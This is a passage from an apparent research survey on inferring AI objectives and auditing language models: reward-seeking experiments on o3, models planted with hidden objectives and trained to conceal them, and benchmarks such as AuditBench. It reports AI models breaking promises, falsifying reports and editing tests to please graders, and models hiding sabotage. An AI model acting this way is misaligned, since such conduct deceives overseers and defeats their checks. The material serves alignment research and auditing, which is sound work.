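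To check the list, Chen and colleagues train a new model on it and calculate

Model-Fit = (average true reward of the model trained on the list) / (average true reward of the model trained on the true reward)

Some experiments used a true reward built from three objectives the researchers chose, and others used existing reward networks. Obj-Disco was the only method tested that consistently scored above 90% across summarising, dialogue, following instructions, and a mixture that included mathematics, code and safety. A simpler method, which showed a language model one random sample and asked for a list of objectives, sometimes came close but was less consistent.

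A Model-Fit of 90% doesn't mean that the list explains 90% of the reward. If the starting model already earns 0.80 and training on the true reward raises this to 0.90, a list that leaves the model unchanged scores 89%. The ratio also depends on where zero is on the reward scale. Average rewards of 2 and 3 give 67%, but adding 10 to every reward raises this to 92% (12/13) without changing any preferences. As with any check based on retraining, a model can also earn a high reward for different reasons. The comparison with other methods on the same task is therefore more informative than the percentage.

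Tests with people showed a smaller advantage. In one test, participants saw an answer from the original trained model and chose the most similar of four others. They picked the answer from the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the simpler method and 20.6% for the untrained model. In another test, participants saw examples that Obj-Disco had selected to illustrate an objective and tried to pick the description of that objective from four options. They succeeded 39.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

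The safety case study used a public reward network designed to encourage helpful dialogue. In one run, the list included specific practical advice (weight 0.35), length (0.27), and "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08). Changing an answer from fully cautious to fully permissive would therefore add 0.08, less than a quarter of the most it could gain by being more specific.

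Across 34 runs, a language model judge flagged at least one misaligned objective in 58.8% of Obj-Disco's lists. The simpler method never produced one. Using a list of 15 objectives chosen in advance produced one in 44.1% of runs, which is within Obj-Disco's margin of error (42% to 75%). An open search has the advantage that nobody has to think of the problem beforehand. But a single run would miss it about 41% of the time, so an auditor should repeat the search. If the runs are independent, three in a row would all miss it about 7% of the time.

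An auditor who can query the reward network can confirm such a finding by comparing its scores for a permissive and a cautious answer to the same prompt. Bou and colleagues used this same network as the ground truth for helpfulness, so a method that perfectly recovered its reward, including any bonus for helping with illegal acts, would have passed their test.

The copies saved during training contributed to these results. In a small comparison, Obj-Disco found the misaligned objective in three of four runs when it used all of them, and in one of four when it used only the first and last.

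### Reward-seeking

None of these methods can distinguish two models that behave identically throughout training. Suppose a model is honest, and the *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards honesty. The model may be honest because its developers want honesty or because honesty earns a high score, and collecting more honest answers won't show which.

Højmark and colleagues define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They distinguish it from reward hacking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account for OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog. A model may skip difficult software tests out of learned habit, without representing a grader, whereas a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes that good behaviour scores well.

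Some models write about their graders while reasoning. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in its training, wrote about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts. But a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and what it writes doesn't always match what it does. The researchers therefore ask whether the model would have acted differently if it had believed something else about the grader. Similarly, a person who goes out without an umbrella may expect sun or may not mind getting wet, and seeing what they do once they believe a forecast of rain helps tell which. The researchers apply this idea by changing a model's beliefs.

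Stating the new belief in a prompt is unreliable. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. A late copy of o3 answered 4. GPT-5.5, however, treated a similar conflict between a grader and a user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. It may have done so because it cared about the user or because it expected the test to reward caring about the user.

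### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The researchers instead fine-tune the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat a false claim as fact. The documents describe what a grader or another party prefers, but they never show an AI model acting on those preferences, because the model being trained might then just copy that behaviour.

Teaching a model only one new belief gives an ambiguous result. If a model learns that its grader likes a certain coding style, it may assume that users like it too and adopt the style for their sake. Early experiments had this problem. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents claiming that European law favoured one style, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted that style.

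To prevent this, Højmark and colleagues put the grader in conflict with another party. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers a feature f, such as double quotation marks in code, while the developers D prefer the alternative. The second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of programs that contain f, then

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers the alternative) − R(G prefers the alternative, D prefers f)

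The gap is 1 if both copies always follow the grader, −1 if both always follow the developers, and 0 if the beliefs make no difference. A general preference for double quotation marks raises both rates, so it largely cancels out in the gap.

The researchers usually report the gap in log-odds:

Δ = log( R₁ / (1 − R₁) ) − log( R₂ / (1 − R₂) )

where R₁ and R₂ are the two rates above. This helps when a feature is already very common or very rare. A rise from 41% to 50% and a rise from 90% to 99% are both nine points. The log-odds gap is 0.4 for the first and 2.4 for the second, which cuts the share of programs without the feature from 10% to 1%.

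### The trend over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four copies of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each copy, they compared every pair among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. They ran each comparison in both directions for three harmless choices of coding style, which required 36 fine-tuned models per copy.

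Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's advantage over each of the other parties was larger in the late copy than in the early one. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the idea that later copies simply learn more from the documents, because that should have widened all the gaps. The rise was clear in two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two, and it comes from a single training run.

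The same method gave more worrying results when honesty conflicted with finishing a task. In one evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool that it needed to complete its work.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
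| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late copy had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task barely changed its behaviour. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

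The comparison shows that the late copy's honesty depended largely on which party wanted it, and that the copy usually followed the grader. An auditor who saw only the 9% might have concluded that it valued honesty. Passive observation could reveal this dependence only if the auditor happened to find situations that differed only in what the model believed about the grader.

### Checks on the measurement

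To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. But on the three other evaluations, the version trained to please the user slightly favoured the grader over the user on average. The researchers think that this version had learned its role poorly and that the original model already leaned towards the grader. That explanation is plausible, but they could offer it only because they knew how they had trained the model, and the same result in an unfamiliar model would have looked like reward-seeking.

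Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, provided a more independent test. It had trained two models to pass coding tests by any means, and both had learned to edit the test files. For one coding style on short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood's researchers already had the impression that the training had affected Kimi less strongly. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than editing them.

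A low gap is harder to interpret than a high one. The researchers had to revise their documents and training method many times before the new beliefs reliably affected behaviour. Even then, a model could recall a belief when asked but fail to use it while coding. A gap near zero might therefore mean that the model's objectives don't involve its grader or that the fine-tuning didn't work. Fine-tuning may also change the model in ways unrelated to the new belief, and the researchers did not broadly check for such changes.

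A high gap shows that the model follows the grader in these tasks, but the method can't distinguish between motivations that would produce the same behaviour. The model may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or it may want to score well so that nobody modifies it and it can pursue another goal later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that AI safety researchers have paid too little attention to motivations that are close to reward-seeking but carry different risks.

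In a different intervention, Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of being graded while the model worked. This reduced the reward and some of the behaviours that graders reward. The changes were mostly superficial matters of style and presentation, according to passages from Anthropic's system card quoted in the comments on *Measuring Reward Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a LessWrong post about the Apollo and OpenAI study.

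In the same comments, one of the study's authors expected that training on fake documents might stop working as models get better at noticing false information. A model that recognised the documents as fake could hide its preference for pleasing its grader, which would shrink the gap even if the preference remained.

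## Building tests when the right answer is hidden

Testers need to know a system's real objective to mark an inferred one right or wrong, but people mostly infer objectives for systems whose real objective nobody knows. For example, an auditor who concludes that a video feed treats outrage as worth three extra minutes of viewing has no true figure to compare with that estimate. Some researchers get around this by choosing the objective themselves, then either simulating an expert who follows it or training it into a model and hiding it from the auditors. Others check whether the inferred objective predicts new behaviour, or ask people whether a description of it fits.

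### Simulated experts

Simulated experts are the easiest solution. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) used them to build the first suite of diagnostic tasks for methods that learn rewards or policies from people. At the time, most benchmarks were complex environments in which a bad score could have many causes. The DERAIL tasks are tiny, and each checks for a single skill or fault.

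In one task, a safe route leads to a goal worth 1, while a shortcut leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state worth −100. A method that treats chance outcomes as the expert's choices, as the original maximum entropy method does, may infer a reward that favours the shortcut.

Two other tasks differ in the reward for each step. In the first, every step earns +1, so the agent should keep going. In the second, every step earns −1, so it should end the episode at once. Two implementations of GAIL were biased towards long episodes, so they matched the expert on the first task and did worse than random on the second. A third was biased towards short episodes and had the opposite results. A tester who used only one of these tasks could have mistaken the bias for skill.

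Another task shows that missing evidence can cause a low score. The expert starts at the top of a small tree and always goes right, to the best of four leaves. The learner starts on the left branch, which the expert never visits, so the demonstrations don't show which of that branch's two leaves is better. A learner that can ask for comparisons could find out.

Behaviour cloning, which infers no reward, often came close to the best possible return in the DERAIL test suite, but it did little better than random on tasks with large continuous state spaces, such as sorting a list of numbers. A high score on the tasks where cloning does well is no evidence that a method has inferred the expert's reward. DERAIL's experts were also optimal, so the suite can't test how well a method works when people plan badly.

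### Planting an objective in a language model

Nobody can compute the optimal policy for "be helpful", but developers can train a chosen objective into a language model and ask other people to find it. Højmark and colleagues checked their measure of reward-seeking on models of this kind. The best-known example is a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, which Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes. The researchers planted the objective as follows:

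1. They invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate.
2. They taught the model Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models really make these errors.
3. They trained it to exploit some of them.
4. In parallel, they trained it never to admit why it behaved this way.

They then found that the model also exploited the errors it had not practised exploiting. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except the model's belief that reward models score them highly. If the model had only learned separate habits, it would not have shown the behaviours it hadn't practised, so the result is good evidence that it had learned the general objective of pleasing reward models.

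Four teams who knew nothing about the objective or the training then investigated the model. Three of them could also study a representative sample of its training data. After the teams had explored the model freely, the researchers told each one about one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused that behaviour and what else the model did for the same reason. To succeed, a team had to answer that the model exploited systematic errors in reward models, and list the errors. The three teams with training data succeeded and the fourth failed.

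The successful teams all found the few training documents that described the errors, and could then read the list of errors or ask the model for it. In the fastest team, one researcher found these documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features people can interpret. An ordinary text search for documents about unintended AI behaviour found them just as well. Anthropic warns that a real model's training data may not include a few documents that explain everything wrong with it.

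The autoencoder was more useful in a follow-up test. When the model put chocolate in an omelette, a text search based on the recipe found only other recipes, but features about reward-model errors were active in the network. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that the features helped cause the model to add the chocolate.

### AuditBench

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI auditors can start afresh every time. By July 2025, an Anthropic AI auditor had found seven of ten planted behaviours, according to the company's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) then introduced a public suite of 56 models for AI auditors to investigate.

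Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Most of these are single habits, so naming one is a smaller achievement than finding the objective behind 52 behaviours. To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on chats that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it.

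In the project's March 2026 announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models trained on documents initially admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on chats on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained every model to conceal its behaviour. One version learned only from examples of answers that did so, and the other also learned from examples of confessions to avoid. Combining the two ways of planting a behaviour with the two ways of concealing it gives four models for each behaviour.

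The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions a model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses, and another language model decides whether any of them is right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text with no chat format | 58.0% |
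| The model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second language model to write many varied prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques scored 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than chat alone. The investigator often neglected them, and it never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without the second model. Honesty steering did harm because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to follow false leads.

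The planting method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on chats and given the stronger one. Text completion with the helper reached 86.6% on the first group. No tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the second group.

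Some of the successes relied on traces of the training data. One model praises everything that Anthropic's researchers show it and treats other people normally. When asked to write the user's side of a conversation, it often wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator used this as a clue. An objective that a model picked up gradually in ordinary training might leave no such clue.

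Ten guesses is also generous. An auditor who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten of them and be right 71% of the time (10/14) without questioning the model. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't give Haiku the list, but the list has been public since February 2026, so newer models may have been trained on it.

AuditBench doesn't penalise wrong guesses, and every model in it has something to find, so its success rate doesn't reflect false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models in its test. The researchers had also trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, but had not trained them to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Two harmless models are too few to measure a false-alarm rate, since an auditor who wrongly flags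 half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

### Side effects of planting

One planting method might make a behaviour easier to find by making it stronger. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by adjusting the training of 61 small models so that those with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks were harmless, such as mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. Tools that read a model's internal activity still detected quirks much better in some models than in others. No planting method was consistently the easiest to detect across quirks and tools.

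The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into the model's original preference training instead of adding it afterwards, and usually much harder when a model learned it from another model's answers. Most suites add the quirk at the end, so they probably overstate how well these tools would find an objective that came from a model's main training.

Planting a behaviour in a model can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) proposes three checks. The model should show the behaviour when its trigger is present and not when the trigger is removed. It should be about as capable as the original model. On unrelated prompts, its writing and internal activity should look like the original's.

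They applied these checks to 80 models from Pando, a suite in which a small model follows a hidden rule to decide, for example, whether to buy a car. The models scored 86% of the original model's mark for chat quality and 47% of its mark for the naturalness of their reasoning. Retraining on the same rules with DPO raised both scores. The logit lens, one of nine tools they tried, translates a network's intermediate activity into words. It tended to become more useful for finding the rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. A tool that fails on a model with impaired general abilities might therefore still work on one without that impairment.

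Sheshadri and colleagues found a fault in their own suite. In 20.3% of the transcripts they sampled, the model continued past the end of its answer and wrote the user's reply. The cause was an error in the data for the stronger concealment training, where on average 11.2% of the pairs had a user's message in place of the model's answer. An auditor who reported this behaviour would have been right about the model but earned no credit. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. The success rates above come from the corrected models.

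### Checking that the planted behaviour is there

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 AuditBench models before using them to test an auditing method of their own. They registered two criteria in advance:

1. On prompts that should trigger the behaviour, the model shows it more than 50% of the time.
2. The model shows it more often than the original model does, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is above 20 percentage points.

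Seven of the 13 passed. The six that failed were supposed to flatter users, defer to users' mistakes, promote themselves, favour Russia, write reward functions that are easy to cheat, and hide messages about AI welfare in synthetic data.

A model can show the behaviour and still fail the test. One that favours Russia in 40% of its answers, compared with 2% for the original, has clearly changed but fails the first criterion. One that flatters 95% of users, compared with 80% for the original, fails the second. The number of prompts also matters. If the rates are 60% and 35%, the interval for the difference is about 6 to 44 points with 50 prompts per model, which fails. With 1,000 prompts per model, it narrows to about 21 to 29 points, which passes.

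The screening affects how to read an auditor's failures. An auditor that finds all seven behaviours that passed and none of the six that failed scores 54% on the full set and 100% on the screened one. The lower score partly reflects behaviours that may be too faint to find, or that the original model shares. But dropping every faint behaviour makes the test easier than a real audit, where the objective may rarely be visible in what the model does.

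The result has little bearing on the success rates in the earlier table, because Kane and colleagues screened versions based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, whereas those rates come from the Llama versions. The chat-only investigator reliably found flattery and self-promotion in the Llama models, although both behaviours failed the screening in Qwen. Sheshadri and colleagues had also checked that every Llama model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did. Anyone who uses the Qwen versions should still check each one first.

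### Judging descriptions

Auditors usually answer in words, so someone has to judge whether the answer is correct. One AuditBench model becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Investigators who read summaries describing this growing enthusiasm reported that the model was sycophantic, which counted as a miss. A more lenient judge might have accepted the answer.

The judge's knowledge also matters. For two of their four main tools, Szablewski and colleagues had one language model guess the quirk without being told it and another score the guess. For the other two, they skipped the guess and measured how much of the tool's output was related to the known quirk. A judge who is looking for "submarine" can spot it more easily among 100 words, so the second kind of score is weaker evidence of whether an auditor would have found the quirk.

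The difficulty remains when people do the judging. The low success rate in Chen and colleagues' matching test (about 40%) could be due to bad descriptions, unclear examples or inattentive participants. People may also accept a description because it sounds plausible. The auditing game with four teams was stricter because each team had to list behaviours that the researchers could check one by one.

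Another strict standard is prediction. In Pando, an agent infers the model's rule and then uses it to predict decisions it hasn't seen. Differently worded rules get the same score if they give the same answers. Suppose the true rule is to buy a car only if it is at most ten years old and costs at most $20,000. An agent that inferred "reject a car if it is over ten years old or costs over $20,000, and buy it otherwise" would rightly get full marks. But if the test contains no cars that are over ten years old and cost at most $20,000, an agent that inferred "buy any car that costs at most $20,000" would get full marks too, even though its rule ignores age.

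### Recovering a policy without its objective

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) also scores predictions, but its learners have to recover a policy. The targets are 75 hidden programs that play five games, including poker and BattleSnake, in which snakes compete for food on a grid. Language models wrote the programs for tournaments. In each of five rounds, a learner watches the target play 20 games and then submits a program meant to make the same moves. The learner may also write up to five opponents per round to see how the target responds.

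The score comes from held-out games. In each position, a distance between 0 and 1 measures how much the two programs' actions differ, so that in poker a bet of 90 chips instead of 100 is a smaller error than folding. The main result is

recovery = 1 − (lowest average distance in any round) / (average distance of a simple starting program)

If the starting program is at distance 0.50 and the learner's best attempt is at 0.14, recovery is 72%. GPT-5 did best of the twelve language models, at 71.9%, and GPT-oss-120b did worst, at 33.8%. These scores are somewhat generous because they are based on the best round, chosen in hindsight. The final program was worse than an earlier one for 16% to 55% of the targets, depending on the learner.

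Writing opponents is a limited form of experiment because the learner has to bring about each position through play, whereas Amin and Singh's ideal experimenter could place the target in any position. Rahmani and colleagues compared four learners with and without the ability to write opponents.

| Learner | Average distance, watching only | Average distance, with its own opponents |
|---|---|---|
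| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Only DeepSeek gained much from experimenting. The quality of the experiments probably explains part of the difference. GPT-5 wrote a cautious snake that would survive a long time and so put the target in more varied positions. GPT-5.4-mini often wrote an opponent that did nothing, and in BattleSnake its distance rose from 0.21 to 0.32 when it could experiment. Most of these figures come from one run per target, so differences of 0.01 may be noise.

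Even a perfect score would not establish the objective. GPT-5 inferred that one snake avoids unsafe moves, heads for the nearest food, and prefers vertical moves when two are equally good. That rule could serve the goal of eating, growing or outliving the other snakes, and the preference for vertical moves may serve no goal. The snake is a fixed program that need not represent any goal. If a new version of the game made food poisonous, the snake would keep eating, and a perfect copy would correctly predict this. A learner who had inferred the objective "stay alive" would wrongly predict that the snake would stop, despite having understood what the program's author wanted.

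The copies were still useful. Rahmani and colleagues asked five language models to write programs that would beat a target. All five won more often when given the recovered code than when given only the rules of the game, and most often when given the target's real code.

### A checklist for a sound test

1. The tester has verified the target. A planted objective appears when it should, disappears with its trigger, and extends to cases that its training did not cover. Some of the targets have nothing planted in them.
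2. The test includes situations that the auditor has not seen, chosen so that rival explanations predict different behaviour. For the car-buying rule, that means including old, cheap cars.
3. A method that only imitates takes the same test, along with one that learns nothing. In RoboCode, one of the RevengeBench games, sampling other programs from the pool gave an average distance of 0.10. Three of the four learners in the table did worse, at 0.16 to 0.19.
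4. Equivalent answers earn equal credit. For reward functions, this requires a distance that ignores scale and potential shaping. For descriptions, it requires a judge who accepts paraphrases, or a score based on predictions.
5. The tester reports uncertainty across both targets and repeated runs. Three successes among four teams are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. When Rahmani and colleagues ran Gemma five times on every target, the runs largely agreed on which BattleSnake programs were hardest to recover, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. For the game Halite, the correlation was only 0.14.

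## Judging decisions against an inferred objective

An auditor who has inferred a system's objective can use it to judge the system's decisions. A decision may fail to follow from the inferred objective, or it may follow from that objective but not serve the intended one. If a decision doesn't serve the intended objective, the auditor needs to know whether the system had wrong beliefs or wrong priorities, because the remedies differ.

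### A diagnosis with three options

Suppose a hospital's AI system reads a patient's record and then diagnoses an illness, rules it out or defers to a doctor. The hospital's intended costs are 1 for a false alarm, 9 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. If the patient is ill with probability p, the expected costs are

diagnose: 1 × (1 − p)

rule out: 9 × p

defer: 0.5

Diagnosing has a lower expected loss than deferring when p is above 50%, and ruling the illness out does when p is below 0.5/9, or about 5.6%. Between those thresholds the system should defer. For a patient with a 20% chance of illness, ruling it out has an expected loss of 1.8, compared with 0.5 for deferring. That patient will probably turn out to be healthy, but a system that keeps making this choice will lose an average of 1.3 more per patient than one that defers.

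Three systems could make the same bad decision about this patient for different reasons. Each gives deferring a cost of 0.5.

| System | Its estimate of p | Its cost for a missed illness | Cost of ruling out, by its own numbers | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 9 | 0.27 | Wrong belief |
| B | 20% | 2 | 0.40 | Wrong priorities |
| C | 20% | 9 | 1.80 | Ignores its own objective |

A and B act consistently, since ruling out has a lower expected loss than deferring by their own estimates and weights. A better estimate of the risk would correct A, and a greater weight on missed illnesses would correct B. C already has the right estimate and weights, so the hospital would have to look for another cause.

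The hospital can't always divide the blame between beliefs and priorities. A fourth system might estimate the probability of illness, p, at 3% and also assign a missed illness a loss of only 2. Correcting only the probability would raise its expected loss from ruling out the illness to 0.40, and correcting only the loss would raise it to 0.27. The system would still rule out the illness in either case, and would defer only if the hospital corrected both errors.

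### From thresholds to costs

The calculation also works backwards. Suppose an auditor sees that a system rules the illness out below probability L, diagnoses it above probability U and defers in between. At each threshold the two neighbouring options must cost the same, so

cost of deferring / cost of a false alarm = 1 − U

cost of a missed illness / cost of a false alarm = (1 − U) / L

From the hospital's own thresholds of 50% and 5.6%, the auditor recovers a cost of 0.5 for deferring and 9 for a missed illness. A system with thresholds of 80% and 10% acts as if deferring costs 0.2 and a missed illness costs 2. The auditor learns only the ratios between the costs, not their scale.

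An auditor can infer less from some policies. If a system defers for every patient, the record contains no thresholds, and any set of penalties fits as long as the penalty for deferring is low enough. If it never defers and switches from ruling out to diagnosing at a 10% probability of illness, the penalty for a missed illness must be 9 times the penalty for a false alarm, but the auditor learns only that the penalty for deferring is at least 0.9 times the false-alarm penalty.

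### Costs fitted to language models

In the medical study described earlier, Yamin and colleagues used the softmax rule to fit these three costs to language models' reported probabilities and decisions. They then calculated the lowest-cost option for each patient under the fitted costs and counted how often the models had chosen it.

The patients came from four domains. The data for two of them came from hospital heart records and a public diabetes dataset. For the other two, fever and crying in children, clinicians specified probability models. The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They also asked each model to state the costs it would use, once for the task in general and once with a particular patient's details.

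| Model | Decisions that match the fitted costs | Match its general self-report | Match its self-report for particular patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

The models' self-reports often overstated how much more weight they gave to avoiding a missed illness than to avoiding a false alarm. A hospital that asked GPT-5 for its priorities could therefore have expected a more cautious system than it got. Llama's self-report described its decisions nearly as well as the fitted costs did, but mainly because the fitted costs described them poorly.

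The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because the researchers scored them on the same decisions they had used for fitting. On diabetes, the decisions of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched its fitted costs 98.6% of the time and its general self-report 0% of the time. Overfitting probably explains little of this model's gap, because the fit had only three numbers to adjust. A high score can also be easy to reach. Some models deferred almost every time in some settings, and a rule of "always defer" would match those decisions very well without showing how the model weighs the two kinds of error.

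Adding a probability to the decision prompt made the models much more consistent. When the researchers supplied the model's own earlier estimate, between 85% and 100% of decisions matched the newly fitted costs. But the fitted cost of deferring rose relative to the cost of a mistake. The costs therefore depend on the prompt, as do the weights that Murthy and colleagues fitted.

### Checking the reported beliefs

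All these estimates depend on the model's reported probabilities, but random errors in those probabilities seem to change the estimates little. When Yamin and colleagues added noise that changed the probabilities by about 10% on average, the median fitted cost ratios moved by at most 2.5%. Averaging five reports for each patient changed the ratios by less than 2%.

A report could also be unrelated to whatever guides the model's decisions. A companion paper, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), proposed two tests for this, neither of which requires knowing the model's costs. The first compares patients to whom the model gives the same chance of illness, say 20%. If those it diagnosed were ill more often than those it ruled healthy, its decisions used information that the reported probability left out. An agent that reports random numbers and acts at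 random would pass this test, so the second checks that the model moves towards options that suit an ill patient as the reported probability rises. The models' reports left out some information that their decisions revealed, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

A consistent distortion of the reported probabilities would pass both tests. Suppose a system has thresholds of 10% and 80% but always reports half the probability it acts on. The auditor would see thresholds of 5% and 40%, and would infer costs of 0.6 for deferring and 12 for a missed illness, when the real costs are 0.2 and 2. To detect this, the auditor needs evidence about the system's costs or beliefs besides its reports and decisions.

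### Changing the costs or the beliefs

If fitted costs describe a model well, they should help predict how it responds when someone tries to correct them. Yamin and colleagues put target costs in the prompt, asked for new decisions and fitted the costs again. The cost ratios usually moved towards the target, but by very different amounts. For example, if a model starts by treating a missed illness as twice as bad as a false alarm and the target is 8 times as bad, a new ratio of 4 is halfway there on the logarithmic scale they used. GPT-5 was the most likely to land near the target with high reasoning effort and the most likely to stop short with minimal effort. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek the most likely to move in the wrong direction.

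The researchers also predicted how much each prompt would reduce the total cost of the model's decisions, calculated from the target costs and the patients' true conditions. They simulated an ideal decision-maker that used the model's reported probabilities, first with the fitted costs and then with the target costs. For system B and the patient with a 20% chance of illness, the simulated decision would change from ruling out to deferring, and the expected cost would fall by 72%, from 1.8 to 0.5.

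| What the prompt supplied | What the simulation changed | Correlation between predicted and real reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Target costs | Costs, to the target | 0.56 |
| Target costs | Costs, to those fitted after the prompt | 0.91 |
| Correct probability | Beliefs only | −0.26 |
| Correct probability | Beliefs, and costs fitted after the prompt | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.56 means that the predictions account for about a third of the variation in real gains. The predictions are useful for deciding which models most need correction, but they are far from exact. The figures of 0.91 and 0.75 come from simulations that use costs fitted to decisions made after the prompt, so they are not forecasts. They help explain why the forecasts failed. Models adopted the target costs imperfectly, and a prompt meant to correct their beliefs also changed how they weighed the options.

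Testers can separate the two kinds of error more cleanly when they choose the task. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models explicit utilities and uses tasks whose correct probabilities are known, so a tester can compare each belief and each decision with a right answer. The comparison doesn't reveal which priorities a model would adopt if nobody specified any.

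### Bail and the missing outcomes

Researchers who study human decision-makers usually have only past records and can't ask for a probability in every case. Bail is the best-studied example. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, partly by predicting whether the defendant will return to court. In 2018 Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York judges' decisions with those of an algorithm that predicted the risk of a defendant failing to return. In one simulation, following the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

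Such a comparison can make different priorities look like bad predictions, a problem known as *omitted-payoff bias*. Suppose a judge releases someone with a 30% risk of missing court and detains someone with a 20% risk, while the algorithm would do the opposite. If the detained defendant is charged with a serious violent crime, the judge may have predicted both risks correctly but given more weight to violence. Kleinberg and colleagues checked some of the other concerns a judge might have and found that their algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities.

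Bail is a good test case partly because the law limits what a judge should consider. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, notes that the judges in the 2018 study were required to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. This gives researchers an intended objective to measure decisions against, although judges may also have other priorities.

The records also don't show whether detained defendants would have come back to court. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes how this makes it harder to evaluate predictions, since the released defendants aren't a random sample. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with short criminal records, releases 80 and detains 20. Four of the 80 miss court. The 20 might all have appeared or all have failed to, so the rate for the whole group could be anything from 4% to 24%. Applying the 5% rate among released defendants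 to the detained ones would assume that the judge noticed nothing useful in court. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, compare five ways of handling the missing outcomes in Pennsylvania data and warn that the wrong choice can build past decisions into future ones.

A more lenient colleague's decisions can narrow the range if the court assigns cases more or less at random. Suppose this colleague sees 100 similar defendants and releases 96, of whom 5 miss court. If all 100 had been released, at most 9 would have missed court: those 5 and the 4 who were detained. Four of the first judge's released defendants missed court, so at most 5 of the 20 detained ones would have done so, or 25%.

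### Decisions that no costs could justify

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) uses such bounds to build a test that doesn't require knowing the judge's priorities. The judge may give any weight to releasing someone who then misses court and to detaining someone who would have appeared. Whatever the weights, a judge who minimises the expected weighted sum of these errors releases people below some threshold of risk and detains people above it.

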